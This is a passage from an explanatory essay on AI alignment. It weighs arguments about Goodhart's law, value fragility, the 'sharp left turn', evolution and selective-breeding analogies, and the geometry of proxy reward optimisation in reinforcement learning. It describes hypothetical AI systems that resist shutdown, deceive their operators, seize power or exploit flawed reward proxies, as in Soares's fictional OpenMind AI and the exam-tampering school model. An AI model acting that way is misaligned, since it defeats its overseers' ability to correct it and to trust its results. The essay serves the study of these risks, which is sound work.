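The two pictures differ on whether the correlation holds in the larger set. The set's size alone doesn't determine this, since the ball can grow a million times larger without weakening the correlation. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, and he notes that its defenders need to say much more about when and why the correlation would break down. The answer depends partly on how common very large errors are, which is a question for probability theory.

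Even if the correlation does vanish, a random point is a bad outcome only if most points are bad. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a random point was one of the language model's ordinary answers. So if hard selection brings true value back to its starting level, people lose only the benefit of the selection. Yudkowsky is instead considering every arrangement of matter and energy that a superintelligence could reach. Almost all of those arrangements contain nothing alive, so their average value is close to zero. The same loss of correlation would be catastrophic in that case, because the matter being rearranged includes the Earth.

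How one picks the random point also matters. One critic of Yudkowsky's essay fairly complained that its central claim wasn't properly defined, because it needs a list of possible goals and a rule for sampling from them. If the sample consists of futures that AIs trained on human data might aim for, many may contain quite a lot that people like, and the average could be well above zero. A random arrangement of atoms is the right comparison only if an AI's goal is no more closely related to human values than that arrangement is, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

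### The sharp left turn

Goodhart's curse assumes that the AI keeps its proxy and merely searches harder for ways to satisfy it. Another argument for the regime-change view is that the goal itself may not survive an increase in capability. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), expects that at some point an AI will begin to do well in fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, until it is powerful enough to threaten the whole world more or less single-handedly. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. His prediction is that the AI's abilities will carry over to the new fields and its good behaviour will not. (Soares works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his main analogy is human evolution.)

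He tells the story of a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals that its operators describe in English. It lets certain characters remove it from a game, which is meant to teach it to accept shutdown. It learns not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and it answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. The team concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn. It still doesn't persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, as it was trained not to, because accurate beliefs are useful everywhere. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts trying to avoid shutdown and to deceive its operators when that helps.

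Soares explains the difference with the image of a well that systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. But these skills serve almost any goal, and he sees no similar well that pulls a system's goal towards the one its designers intended. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky similarly argues that "reality hits back" when an agent has a false belief, but that nothing corrects a goal that fits every test case and goes wrong elsewhere. Soares adds that greater ability will wear down the restrictions designers have put on a system, because an AI that can plan will notice that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal.

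In the ball model, Goodhart's curse concerns what the ball contains, while the sharp left turn concerns a change in the angle. If the angle were 10° while the system was weak and 100° afterwards, true value at a radius of 1000 would be −174 instead of 985. The fixed-angle view could be correct about the effect of a constant mismatch and still give the wrong prediction, because the mismatch its supporters measured would have changed.

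Soares presents this as a summary of his position, not a full argument for it. The prediction is also hard to test. He says a language model's skill at answering moral questions would be weak evidence either way. He would reconsider if researchers came to understand intelligence well enough to undermine his model, or perhaps if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he can't yet say which thresholds. He admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late, and that this is inconvenient for his case.

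Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, objects that pessimists often treat an AI's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He thinks anyone who counts the first as evidence should also count the second. In his view, the good behaviour of AI systems has carried over fairly well to somewhat unfamiliar inputs. This is evidence against the idea that training produces only a shallow imitation of good behaviour, but it is weaker evidence against Soares's own prediction, which concerns systems whose options are far more unfamiliar than those inputs.

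### Which values are fragile

Carlsmith has since separated several claims that people often conflate when they call value fragile. One is value fragility itself, which he applies to agents whose values still differ slightly after full reflection. Another is that reflection doesn't converge, so people who start with slightly different desires will still disagree after thinking everything through. Either claim can be true without the other. Human values could be fragile even if all humans converged on them, though no human would then suffer for it. And if humans never quite agreed, they might still find one another's ideal futures pleasant to live in.

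He doubts that both claims hold for humans. He expects that slightly different versions of the same person would often end up with the same values. When he imagines various other people's ideal futures, he wouldn't be surprised if many of them were pretty great. He offers these as guesses.

Some values aren't fragile. If one agent wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants at least one, the first agent's ideal future fully satisfies the second. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent that stopped after one paperclip would fall far short of what the other wants. People who care mainly about preventing suffering also have values that aren't fragile. A universe of paperclips or rocks contains no suffering, so a random arrangement of matter is close to ideal for them.

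A little niceness can also help, especially when an agent's wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose an AI controls 100 units of resources and gives people's goals a tenth of the weight it gives its own. If each unit is worth as much as the last, the AI keeps all 100 and people get nothing. But if value grows with the square root of resources, for both the AI and people, the AI does best by giving people about one unit, which provides about 10% of the value they would have got from all 100. The AI gives people's goals the same weight in both cases, and the outcomes differ only because each extra unit adds less value than the last in the second case.

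A third claim is that real agents will optimise hard enough for this to matter. The standard example of a misaligned AI, which turns everything into paperclips, is assumed to have only one goal, always seek more resources, and care about the distant future as much as the present. A real system might have many goals that interact in complicated ways, and some might be rules about how to act rather than outcomes to bring about.

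The paperclip AI is also a poor example of a small mismatch. Its goal is so far from what people want that even a weak attempt to achieve it produces almost nothing they value. Carlsmith suggests considering instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd concepts of all three. In ordinary situations it would behave much like an AI with the right concepts, and it is far from clear how hard it would have to optimise before their behaviour diverged radically. Anyone who thinks that small errors are disastrous needs to explain why they would be disastrous in this case, which the paperclip example doesn't do.

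In his 2025 essay, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith accepts the fragility claim for one kind of AI. He agrees that if an AI has long-term goals that aren't exactly right, gives no real weight to anything that is exactly right, and optimises extremely hard, the result will be roughly worthless to humans. He thinks the idea that an AI's motives must be exactly right is in the background of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he shares their concern that AIs built with today's methods will continue to have strange motives.

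But Carlsmith thinks people only need an AI that follows instructions and turns down opportunities to seize power, not one they would trust to run the universe, and he argues that this leaves more room for error. Image classifiers make mistakes no human would make, but they get enough real cases right that people can still rely on them for many purposes. An AI with strange motives could likewise be safe if it behaved well in every dangerous situation it actually met. This doesn't help if the AI also has long-term goals of its own, since it might then look for a plan that technically breaks none of its rules. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives in systems smarter than people.

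### One human against another

The argument for fragility applies to humans as well as AIs. It assumes only two sets of values that differ slightly and an optimiser that pushes one of them to the limit, and humans' values also differ slightly from one another. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endless repetitions of a single perfect experience, or with life in an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, either would ruin the future, so if these friends still held their views after reflection, they would be no better than an AI that makes paperclips.

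The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route, so a passenger can take any of them. After West Oakland they separate, and the Red Line ends in Richmond and the Green Line in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories also agree about familiar cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people developed the theories to fit them. Taken to extremes, one theory implies that we should create a universe of rats on heroin, and another that we should sing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

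Taken far enough, this argument becomes absurd. If every slight difference in values were fatal, nobody could trust anyone else with great power, or even their own future self, since reading a book or falling in love might change their values a little. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks plenty of humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who agrees has accepted that some small differences are harmless even under extreme optimisation, and needs to explain why an AI's differences would be harmful. The explanation may be that humans are much closer to each other than to any AI, but the argument as Carlsmith reconstructs it sets no limit on how small a difference can be and still cause disaster.

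Matthew Barnett used the comparison with humans differently in a comment on the essay. He argued that if people's values don't overlap, then every new person dilutes everyone else's power, and population growth should be bad for anyone already alive. He doubts that he would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. He thinks the same about an Earth with 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs, as long as they aren't prone to war or likely to unite against humans. He concluded that an argument which implies ordinary population growth is bad probably has something wrong with it.

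Another reader answered Barnett in the comment thread that opens with *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. This reader pointed out that people's concerns overlap a great deal in everyday life, which isn't extreme optimisation. Practically nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, for example. Alice's ordinary actions don't tend to make Bob worse off, but he might still be horrified if she became dictator of the universe and rebuilt the galaxies to her own taste. Barnett replied that most cooperation comes from self-interest. A completely selfish baker would still sell bread and obey the law, because cheats lose customers and go to prison. The reader thought this underestimated how much an economy depends on people who stay honest when they could get away with fraud.

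They disagree about whether people cooperate out of kindness or prudence, but this hardly affects the dispute about fragility, because Barnett's examples all involve agents who need something from each other. According to the argument for fragility, disaster follows only if an agent needs nothing from anyone, so ordinary population growth isn't a counterexample. Barnett does show that different values are not dangerous in themselves. Years earlier, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay had made the related point that an agent can relentlessly optimise a single goal only if it gains and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

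Carlsmith also thinks that much of the problem is about the balance of power, but he warns against taking too much comfort from this. If many AIs with different goals shared control of the world, one wanting staples and another thumbtacks, they might bargain among themselves while humans had nothing to offer them.

Perhaps the best explanation of why humans might be safer for each other comes from the same thread. One of the things a person wants may be for other people to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be. More optimisation then doesn't make their values diverge, because one person's values refer directly to the other's. The commenter thought it plausible, though not obvious, that a well-chosen person would keep this concern for others after long reflection. An AI could in principle have the same concern, and then it wouldn't need an exact copy of human values. But its designers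 would have to define "what people want" for it, and Yudkowsky's AI gave people heroin because of a mistake in that definition.

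## New options and the evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's AI turned to heroin once it knew enough to discover it, although the mistake in its goal had been there from the start. Something similar may have happened to humans. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food, which led them to calories when the sweet foods available were fruit and honey. Shops now sell drinks that taste as sweet as fruit juice but contain almost no calories, so the same taste no longer always leads people to calories.

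Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as their main evidence about what training does to an AI's goals. Some critics reply that we can learn almost nothing about AI from evolution, and at least one thinks it supports the opposite conclusion.

### A menu with one new item

Suppose a forager chooses food by sweetness, but only calories matter for survival. The table gives rounded figures per 100 grams for five foods a forager might have found and one modern food. Sugar content is used as a rough measure of sweetness.

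| Food | Sweetness (grams of sugar, or equivalent) | Calories |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 15 |
| Strawberries | 5 | 30 |
| Figs | 16 | 75 |
| Dates | 65 | 280 |
| Honey | 80 | 300 |
| Water with 1 gram of sucralose | 600 | 0 |

The five natural foods rank in the same order by sweetness as by calories, and the correlation between the two is above 0.99. Sucralose is an artificial sweetener that is about 600 times as sweet as sugar and provides practically no energy. Water sweetened with sucralose therefore ranks first by sweetness and last by calories. (People would stop tasting increases in sweetness long before 600 times that of sugar, but the order would be the same.) Over all six items, the correlation is −0.29.

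Searching harder has a different effect. The optimiser described at the start makes each option e^(k·g) times as likely. Here g is sweetness, measured in units of 100 grams of sugar. The table below shows the forager's expected calories.

| Strength of search | Five natural foods | With the sweetened water added |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 (random choice) | 140 | 117 |
| k = 1 | 181 | 3 |
| k = 10 | 296 | 0 |

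At k = 1 the forager is only about twice as likely to take honey as leaves, but that is enough to make it choose the sweetened water 98% of the time once it is available. Without the sweetened water, searching ten times harder only brings the forager closer to the 300 calories in honey. The harm is large only when the new option is combined with some search. A forager that chose by calories would lose nothing in either case, because it could still choose the best of the old options.

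Real people don't live on sucralose. They get hungry again, and most still use ordinary sugar most of the time. The menu also leaves out meat and nuts, which are high in calories but not sweet, and people have a separate taste for fat. Having several drives makes it harder for one new product to satisfy them all without providing nourishment.

### Why people have so many drives

According to Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, no human before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of *inclusive genetic fitness*. Inclusive fitness is roughly how many copies of an organism's genes reach later generations, through its own offspring and relatives who share those genes. Natural selection favoured whatever raised it, but the resulting brains don't aim at it.

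An animal that cared only about fitness is possible in principle. It would eat because it had worked out that starving animals leave no offspring, give up fatty food as soon as fat became harmful, and have no reason to use condoms. According to Yudkowsky, no such animal evolved because animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. Early animals could not foresee that offspring that ate fat now would live through the winter, so natural selection favoured brains that found fat rewarding. The rewards that worked came soon after the behaviour and correlated with reproduction in the long run.

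When brains evolved the ability to plan, they used it to pursue what they already found rewarding. Replacing all those rewards with a single goal would have required a complete redesign, which natural selection can't do in one step. People therefore ended up with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", for food, sex, status, music, children and much else. All of these were once correlated with reproduction, and people now pursue them whether or not they still are.

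Yudkowsky is glad about this. He asks what else people would do with the galaxies, and whether anyone would want to fill them with maximally efficient replicators. But when people build an AI, they are in the position that natural selection was in, and the AI is in theirs. Yudkowsky and Soares draw that comparison in their 2025 book. As *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises the relevant chapter, evolution optimised humans purely for reproduction, yet humans don't mind wearing condoms, so nobody should expect better from gradient descent. (Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, and works by adjusting the network's internal numbers in small steps that improve its score.)

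The standard examples of new options, contraception and ice cream, are less clear-cut than sucralose, which no forager could have made. Condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, and many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. Contraception became cheaper and more reliable in the twentieth century, so its newness is partly a matter of degree. Ice cream is a more doubtful example still. Yudkowsky has said that nothing in our ancestors' world combined so much sugar, salt and fat. However, one reader worked out that honey poured over animal fat contains more sugar and more fat than ice cream, and both ingredients were available. If so, cooks found ice cream by searching harder among combinations that already existed.

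### Whether humans count as a failure

Jacob Cannell denies that evolution failed to align humans. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that only the score on genetic fitness matters, and that humans have an extraordinary one. People may not think about their genetic fitness when they eat or have sex, but there are billions of them. If a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, he puts humans above 10,000. He thinks Soares is like an engineer who criticises one detail of a design without noticing how well the whole thing works.

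If intelligence tended to make species stop reproducing, which would be a real failure, Cannell would also expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped having children as they became more intelligent. Nobody has found any, but this is weak evidence, because no other species is known to have reached that stage and survived it either, so humans are still the only case. He adds that some people, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines, deliberately try to have many descendants. If other drives stopped producing children, the genes behind that attitude would become more common.

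Cannell's critics object that he uses the wrong measure of success. Suppose that carriers of gene A have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but that every copy of A makes everyone, carrier or not, have slightly fewer. Gene B has the opposite effects. If the environment can support only a limited number of animals, A spreads to every member of the species and B disappears, even if the species then dies out. Natural selection therefore favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. By that standard people do badly, because they often knowingly pass up chances to have children.

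Cannell replied that groups and species also compete, and that humans do well by any reasonable measure. His critic answered that no search can ever count as having failed if someone picks out a striking result and then declares that it was the goal all along.

Cannell and his critics also use different baselines. Cannell compares humans with an ordinary ape and concludes that they have become enormously better at spreading their genes. His critics argue that humans still fall far short of what they could achieve if they cared only about their genes. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, remarks that people with that single goal would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor.

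Birth rates are inconclusive evidence. A reader of Cannell's essay gave the world fertility rate as 2.3 children per woman, a little above the 2.1 or so that keeps a population stable, and noted that many developed countries are below that. The world population is more than eight billion and still growing. Some new options have slowed this growth and others have sped it up. Contraception has weakened the link between sex and reproduction, but farming and medicine are also inventions, and they keep so many more children alive that their effect on the total has so far been larger.

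The same reader expects natural selection to correct the fall in fertility, as groups that have more children replace groups that have fewer. Another reader pointed out that people with the most freedom to choose how many children to have tend to choose fewer, and that culture can change faster than genes. Selection takes many generations, so it may never catch up if new options keep arriving within a single one.

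### The reward for eating ice cream

Quintin Pope thinks the comparison with evolution provides roughly no evidence about how hard it is to align a neural network. In his view, people like ice cream because its sugar and fat set off reward circuits in the brain when they eat it, which makes them more inclined to seek it out again. The lesson for AI developers is not to reward a system for bad behaviour. Pope doesn't claim that this is easy, since the reward often comes from another trained network, and developers don't know exactly what that network rewards.

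Pope's main objection is that natural selection acts on the genome, and the genome only sets up how a brain will learn. Children don't inherit what their parents learned, so every generation has to relearn its values from its surroundings. A modern shopper is therefore a new learner, built to the same plan as an ancient forager but trained on different experience. An AI deployed after training is a single system that has already learned something and now meets new inputs. Pope expects two learners with different experience to differ more than one learner does in two settings, so he thinks the evolutionary comparison makes AI look less predictable than it is.

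Natural selection also couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness by changing their reward circuits, because they had no concept of it. Pope compares this to trying to direct a plane to a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage before takeoff, without knowing where the airport is. By contrast, gradient descent acts directly on what a network has learned, and today's networks learn human concepts early. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI trained on a vast amount of human writing has to understand honesty and helpfulness from early on, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. The AI could still understand them without caring about them.

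These are good reasons to doubt that AI training will go wrong in the way that evolution did, but new options could be a problem even if those reasons hold. In Pope's account, the circuit that rewards sweetness is a proxy for calories, and it stays fixed while new foods appear. His remedy is to withhold the reward, which works only if someone recognises the bad option when it comes up. Developers can penalise anything they foresee or observe, whereas natural selection couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. That is a great advantage, but a much more capable system might reach options that never came up in training and that its overseers can't judge.

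### Breeding for friendliness

Natural selection did not prepare humans for supermarkets, but a breeder could have, by offering every generation both sucralose and honey and breeding only from those who preferred honey.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers to compare training to selective breeding. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training, mainly because developers can shape training on purpose. He thinks humans actively bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show now. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding programme carefully at every stage, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. He gives little argument for this view, which is one item in a long list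 of disagreements.

Christiano still expects a breakdown at some level of ability. In a list of his agreements with Yudkowsky, he writes that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. They disagree about how far away the breakdown is and whether people can keep delaying it. Christiano doesn't think a system has to leap from low intelligence to high, since developers can keep training it as it gradually improves. That puts them in a much better position than if the system gained many new options at once.

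*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops the idea with dogs. Over thousands of years of living with people, dogs have acquired a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. According to the essay, gradient descent should do better than breeding because it can adjust each of a network's weights directly instead of waiting for a useful mutation. It can also teach a network complicated concepts that no breeder could encode in a dog's genes.

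But the essay also imagines dogs that become superintelligent. They might build a world full of superhumanly good owners, who play with them more and love them more deeply than people ever did, and remove humanity to make room for it. Dogs' affection for good owners now leads them to treat actual people well, but it might not once they could make better owners. This example parallels the sweetener one, with owners in place of food. The essay responds that breeders would have plenty of time on the way to superintelligence to check the dogs' goals and improve them.

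A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, giving a personal view, had a different reason for doubt. Selection shapes only the traits it acts on, and other traits can turn out in any way. Tigers' prey can't tell orange from green, so nothing selected against a bright orange coat, even though humans see it easily. Breeders who wanted pugs with flat faces also got pugs that struggle to breathe. A reader replied that training tends to find simple solutions, so what matters is whether the simplest solution that fits the training data is a good one, not how many ways training could go wrong. The reader didn't think we could learn that from examples like the tiger.

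### A designer who comes back later

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to support detailed predictions. In a January 2025 essay, he proposes a closer comparison, in which the human genome corresponds to the training code and a single human life corresponds to the training.

He imagines an intelligent designer, Ev, who builds the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and a set of innate drives, such as pain, which teaches them to avoid injury, and a reward for sweetness, which leads them to good food. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds people taking Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, and hormonal contraceptives because they dislike how she arranged reproduction. They satisfy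 their drive to explore by playing video games indoors.

Ev is a designer with foresight, so the story doesn't depend on evolution being blind. It also shows that new options don't require a more powerful brain. People today have basically the same brains as people 100,000 years ago, and everything from nuclear weapons to ice cream came from what people worked out and passed on. Byrnes breaks this process into three parts: people generate ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build further ideas on those without any fixed limit. Each round gives them options that their designer never tested, and nobody from outside has to supply them.

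Byrnes claims that Ev would be surprised, but not that she would be horrified. If medicine one day replaced DNA with another molecule that never caused cancer, whether she minded would depend on whether she had cared about DNA in particular, which Byrnes doesn't specify. He concludes only that the designers of an AI might be just as surprised, and that some of the surprises might be unpleasant.

More optimistic people reply that Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their systems all the time. Byrnes takes this objection seriously, along with an argument he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge that people can usually judge an outcome long before they know how to bring it about. For example, Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. An AI that has learned such preferences would already have a view about many options that nobody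 can reach yet. But he worries that the AI's motives might not survive repeated rounds of new ideas. When he wrote, he thought no publicly available AI system could build on its own discoveries in this way to any significant degree.

One of his readers suggested that goals based on concepts survive new options better than goals based on sensations. Innate drives have to respond to simple signals, such as sugar on the tongue, because a genome can't hold much detail. Educated adults can also want things they understand in the abstract. A hiker who counts calories when packing for a week in the mountains will take honey and leave the sucralose at home, because sucralose is sweet but provides almost no energy. On this view, an AI that wanted human welfare as people understand it would likewise reject new options that only resembled welfare, provided that it really pursued that concept and that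 the concept was right.

### How both sides read the case

The menu closely fits the regime-change view. An observer who had seen only the five natural foods would have found an almost perfect correlation, and would have had no reason from those figures to expect sucralose.

A supporter of the fixed-angle view can answer that the mismatch was never small. If sweetness and calories are separate axes, they are at right angles, and only the available foods linked them, just as the spread of the points linked the two axes in *Goodhart Taxonomy*'s disc. The example therefore doesn't show what happens when a small mismatch meets new options. This answer is correct, but it makes the fixed-angle view much less reassuring. From the five natural foods alone, nobody could have told whether the forager cared about calories or only about sweetness. If engineers can measure a mismatch only over existing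 options, they can't be sure that an angle is small just because it measures small. They can improve their chances of detecting a large mismatch by inventing test cases in which the two goals favour different options, as Christiano's breeder would do and natural selection never did.

The same disagreement affects how people interpret the last 100,000 years. Cannell thinks a huge increase in human ability let people reproduce so successfully that their population is now enormous, and he would hope for a similar result from AI. Byrnes thinks Ev would be even more shocked if she came back in another 100,000 years. For example, if people uploaded their minds to computers and stopped having bodies, they might leave no DNA, however large the population had been. Cannell doesn't accept predictions of human extinction as evidence, because the dispute is about whether great increases in ability end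 that way.

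## How a fixed angle can still produce a sudden change of policy

Adding one new item changed the forager's best option from honey to sweetened water, but sweetness was never a close proxy for calories. The best option can also change suddenly when the proxy is close to the true objective and the angle between them stays fixed, as long as the set of options has corners.

### A triangle of options

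Suppose the true objective, x, is how much a school's pupils learn, and y is the number of exam marks they gain without learning. If the school does nothing, it stays at (0, 0). If it teaches well, it reaches A = (10, 0). If it tampers with the exam, it reaches B = (2, h), where h depends on how much control it has over the marking. By dividing its effort among these options, it can reach any point in the triangle they form.

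The proxy is x cos θ + y sin θ, where x is learning, y is unearned marks, and θ is the angle between the proxy and the true objective. At 12°, each unit of learning adds 0.98 to the proxy and each unearned mark adds 0.21, so the proxy mostly rewards learning. Policy A produces 10 units of learning and no unearned marks, so it scores 10 cos θ. Policy B produces 2 units of learning and h unearned marks, so it scores 2 cos θ + h sin θ. B scores higher than A when tan θ is greater than 8/h.

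With h = 40, that happens at 11.3°. Below this angle the proxy optimum is A, where pupils learn 10 units, and above it the optimum is B, where they learn 2. An 11° mismatch therefore causes no loss, while a 12° mismatch causes a loss of 80% of the achievable value. In the ball model, by contrast, the optimum moves gradually to one side as the angle widens.

The same flip can occur with a constant angle if the school gains more control over the marking.

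| Angle θ | B becomes the proxy optimum when h passes |
|---|---|
| 12° | 37.6 |
| 5° | 91 |
| 1° | 458 |
| 0.1° | 4,584 |

Halving a small angle roughly doubles the value of h at which the school starts to cheat. That could help a great deal in practice if h never gets that large. But if h can grow without limit, the school will eventually cheat at any angle above zero.

Both views describe this school correctly. Its goal stays 12° from the true objective, as the fixed-angle view assumes, but the harm doesn't grow in proportion to its power. The shortfall is zero until h reaches 37.6 and 8 from then on, because A is still available and still worth 10. The early exam results would also have been reassuring, because the school gained no unearned marks while it chose A, so its marks would have tracked learning perfectly.

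Adding options isn't harmful in itself. If the third corner were at (2, −h), optimising the proxy would never lead to it, however large h became. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar point about language models. A method that moves a model far from its starting behaviour may take it somewhere the evaluator is still accurate, while a small change may be enough to exploit a nearby error. We therefore can't tell from distance alone which methods are most vulnerable.

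Tampering also leaves pupils better off than doing nothing, with learning at 2 rather than 0. If tampering lowered learning to −2, it would harm pupils, and with h = 40 the policy would flip at 16.7° instead of 11.3°.

### Policies as points in a flat-sided shape

Real agents have far more than three options, but many of the problems researchers use to study them have the same geometry. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why true value can rise and then fall. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The standard model has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action in each state. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number below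 one.

Each policy in such a model has an *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. For example, in a problem with one state, three actions and γ = 0.9, the discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy that picks the actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 therefore has the occupancy measure (5, 3, 2). If the actions earn rewards of 1, 0 and 4, the expected total reward is 5×1 + 3×0 + 2×4 = 13.

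The same sum works for any number of states, so expected reward is always linear in the occupancy measure. No entry in an occupancy measure can be negative, and the visits to each state must equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are all linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a *convex polytope*, a shape with flat sides and no dents. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state.

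With one state and three actions, the polytope is a triangle. With three states and two actions, it has three dimensions and up to eight corners. The largest random environments that Karwowski and colleagues tested had 512 states and up to four actions, which gives up to 1,536 dimensions and 4⁵¹² deterministic policies. These facts are standard, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same polytope because occupancy measures turn a calculation over endless future steps into an ordinary sum.

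Finding the best policy therefore means maximising a linear function over a polytope, and at least one corner always attains the maximum. As the reward changes direction, the same corner stays best over a range of directions, and then a different corner becomes best. The school's switch from A to B is the simplest case.

Rewards are also lists of numbers with one entry for each state and action, so they are arrows in the same space as the occupancy measures. Part of a reward's arrow may point in a direction in which changing the policy cannot move the occupancy measure. For example, adding 5 to every reward in the three-action example changes the arrow but gives every policy the same extra 50 points. To compare two rewards, Karwowski and colleagues remove this irrelevant part from both arrows and measure the angle between what remains, which they call the *projected angle*. It is zero exactly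 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Which parts are irrelevant depends on how actions lead to states, so the same two rewards can have different projected angles in different environments.

### How true value comes to fall

Training approaches the best corner gradually. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow *steepest ascent*, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope, that is the direction of the proxy arrow, and true value rises as long as the projected angle is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it can't continue straight, so it slides along the face in the direction that still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lead away from the true objective.

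Suppose the school starts at the centre of the triangle, with a third of its effort on each option, and h is 40. Pupils learn 4 units at this point. Whether the angle is 11° or 12°, the school first moves almost directly to the right along nearly the same path, and reaches the edge between A and B when pupils are learning about 7.2 units. At 11° it then turns towards A and true value climbs to 10, but at 12° it turns towards B and true value falls to 2.

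According to Karwowski and colleagues, true reward can start to fall at a face only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's *normal*, the arrow that points straight out of the face. The normal of the edge between A and B is 11.3° from the true objective, so a proxy at 12° is only 0.7° from the normal. The condition holds because 12° is larger than 0.7°.

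The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A proxy at 8° is 3.3° from the normal, so it meets the condition, but the school still turns towards A. In two dimensions, true value falls only if the normal lies between the proxy and true reward arrows. For a single face in any number of dimensions, true value falls if the cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true reward is smaller than the product of the cosines of their angles to the normal.

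A path through a larger polytope can hit many faces and change direction at each one. The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases, so the path hits faces whose normals are closer and closer to the proxy, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely as training continues. In one of the paper's examples, with three states and two actions, the paths are straight segments joined by abrupt turns.

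In a smaller example with two states, Karwowski and colleagues write that past a critical angle "the policy snaps to a different endpoint". The snap happens when they replace one proxy with another at a wider angle. In any single training run, the policy still moves continuously from its starting point to the corner.

### How often it happens in random environments

Karwowski and colleagues then tested how often true reward falls. They used square grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent may slip off, environments with random links between states, and branching trees. In each environment they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. Two random rewards, as arrows in a space with many dimensions, are usually almost at right angles, so the proxies ranged from very close to the true reward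 to nearly unrelated to it.

The researchers optimised each proxy at increasing pressure, starting from almost random behaviour. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points. Nobody had designed these proxies to fail, so the effect doesn't depend on contrived examples. But the figure depends on the mix of proxies and environments, and it isn't an estimate of how often real systems would fail. It also doesn't measure the size of the falls, most of which were small.

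Further tests fit the triangle fairly well. Proxies at wider angles tended to cause larger falls (a correlation of 0.29), and proxies closer to the true reward tended to reach their peak later. Agents that gave less weight to future reward had slightly smaller falls.

The number of states made no significant difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a larger set of options is always more dangerous. But adding states to a random environment is unlike giving the school more control over its exams. The new states get random rewards from the same range as the old ones, and nothing makes them score especially well on the proxy. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when one bad option keeps scoring higher on the proxy.

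### Stopping before the fall

If true value rises before it falls, an obvious remedy is to stop training before the fall. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy arrow, where θ is the largest angle the designers think possible.

A step that gains less than this threshold points more than 90° − θ away from the proxy arrow, so it would lower at least one true reward within θ of the proxy. Before the first such step, none of the possible true rewards falls. If the proxy's gains diminish as training continues, as they do under steepest ascent, no other point on the path has a better worst case than the point just before that step.

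The school's proxy arrow has a length of one, so at 12° the threshold is sin 12°, or about 0.21. Inside the triangle, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance. Along the edge towards B it gains only 0.012, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops the school at the edge. Pupils learn 7.2 units there, and carrying on would have reduced that to 2. At 11° the gain along the edge is also tiny and the rule again stops the school at 7.2, but carrying on would have raised it to 10. The rule can't distinguish the two cases because it is based on how wide the angle may be, not on which side of the proxy the true objective is.

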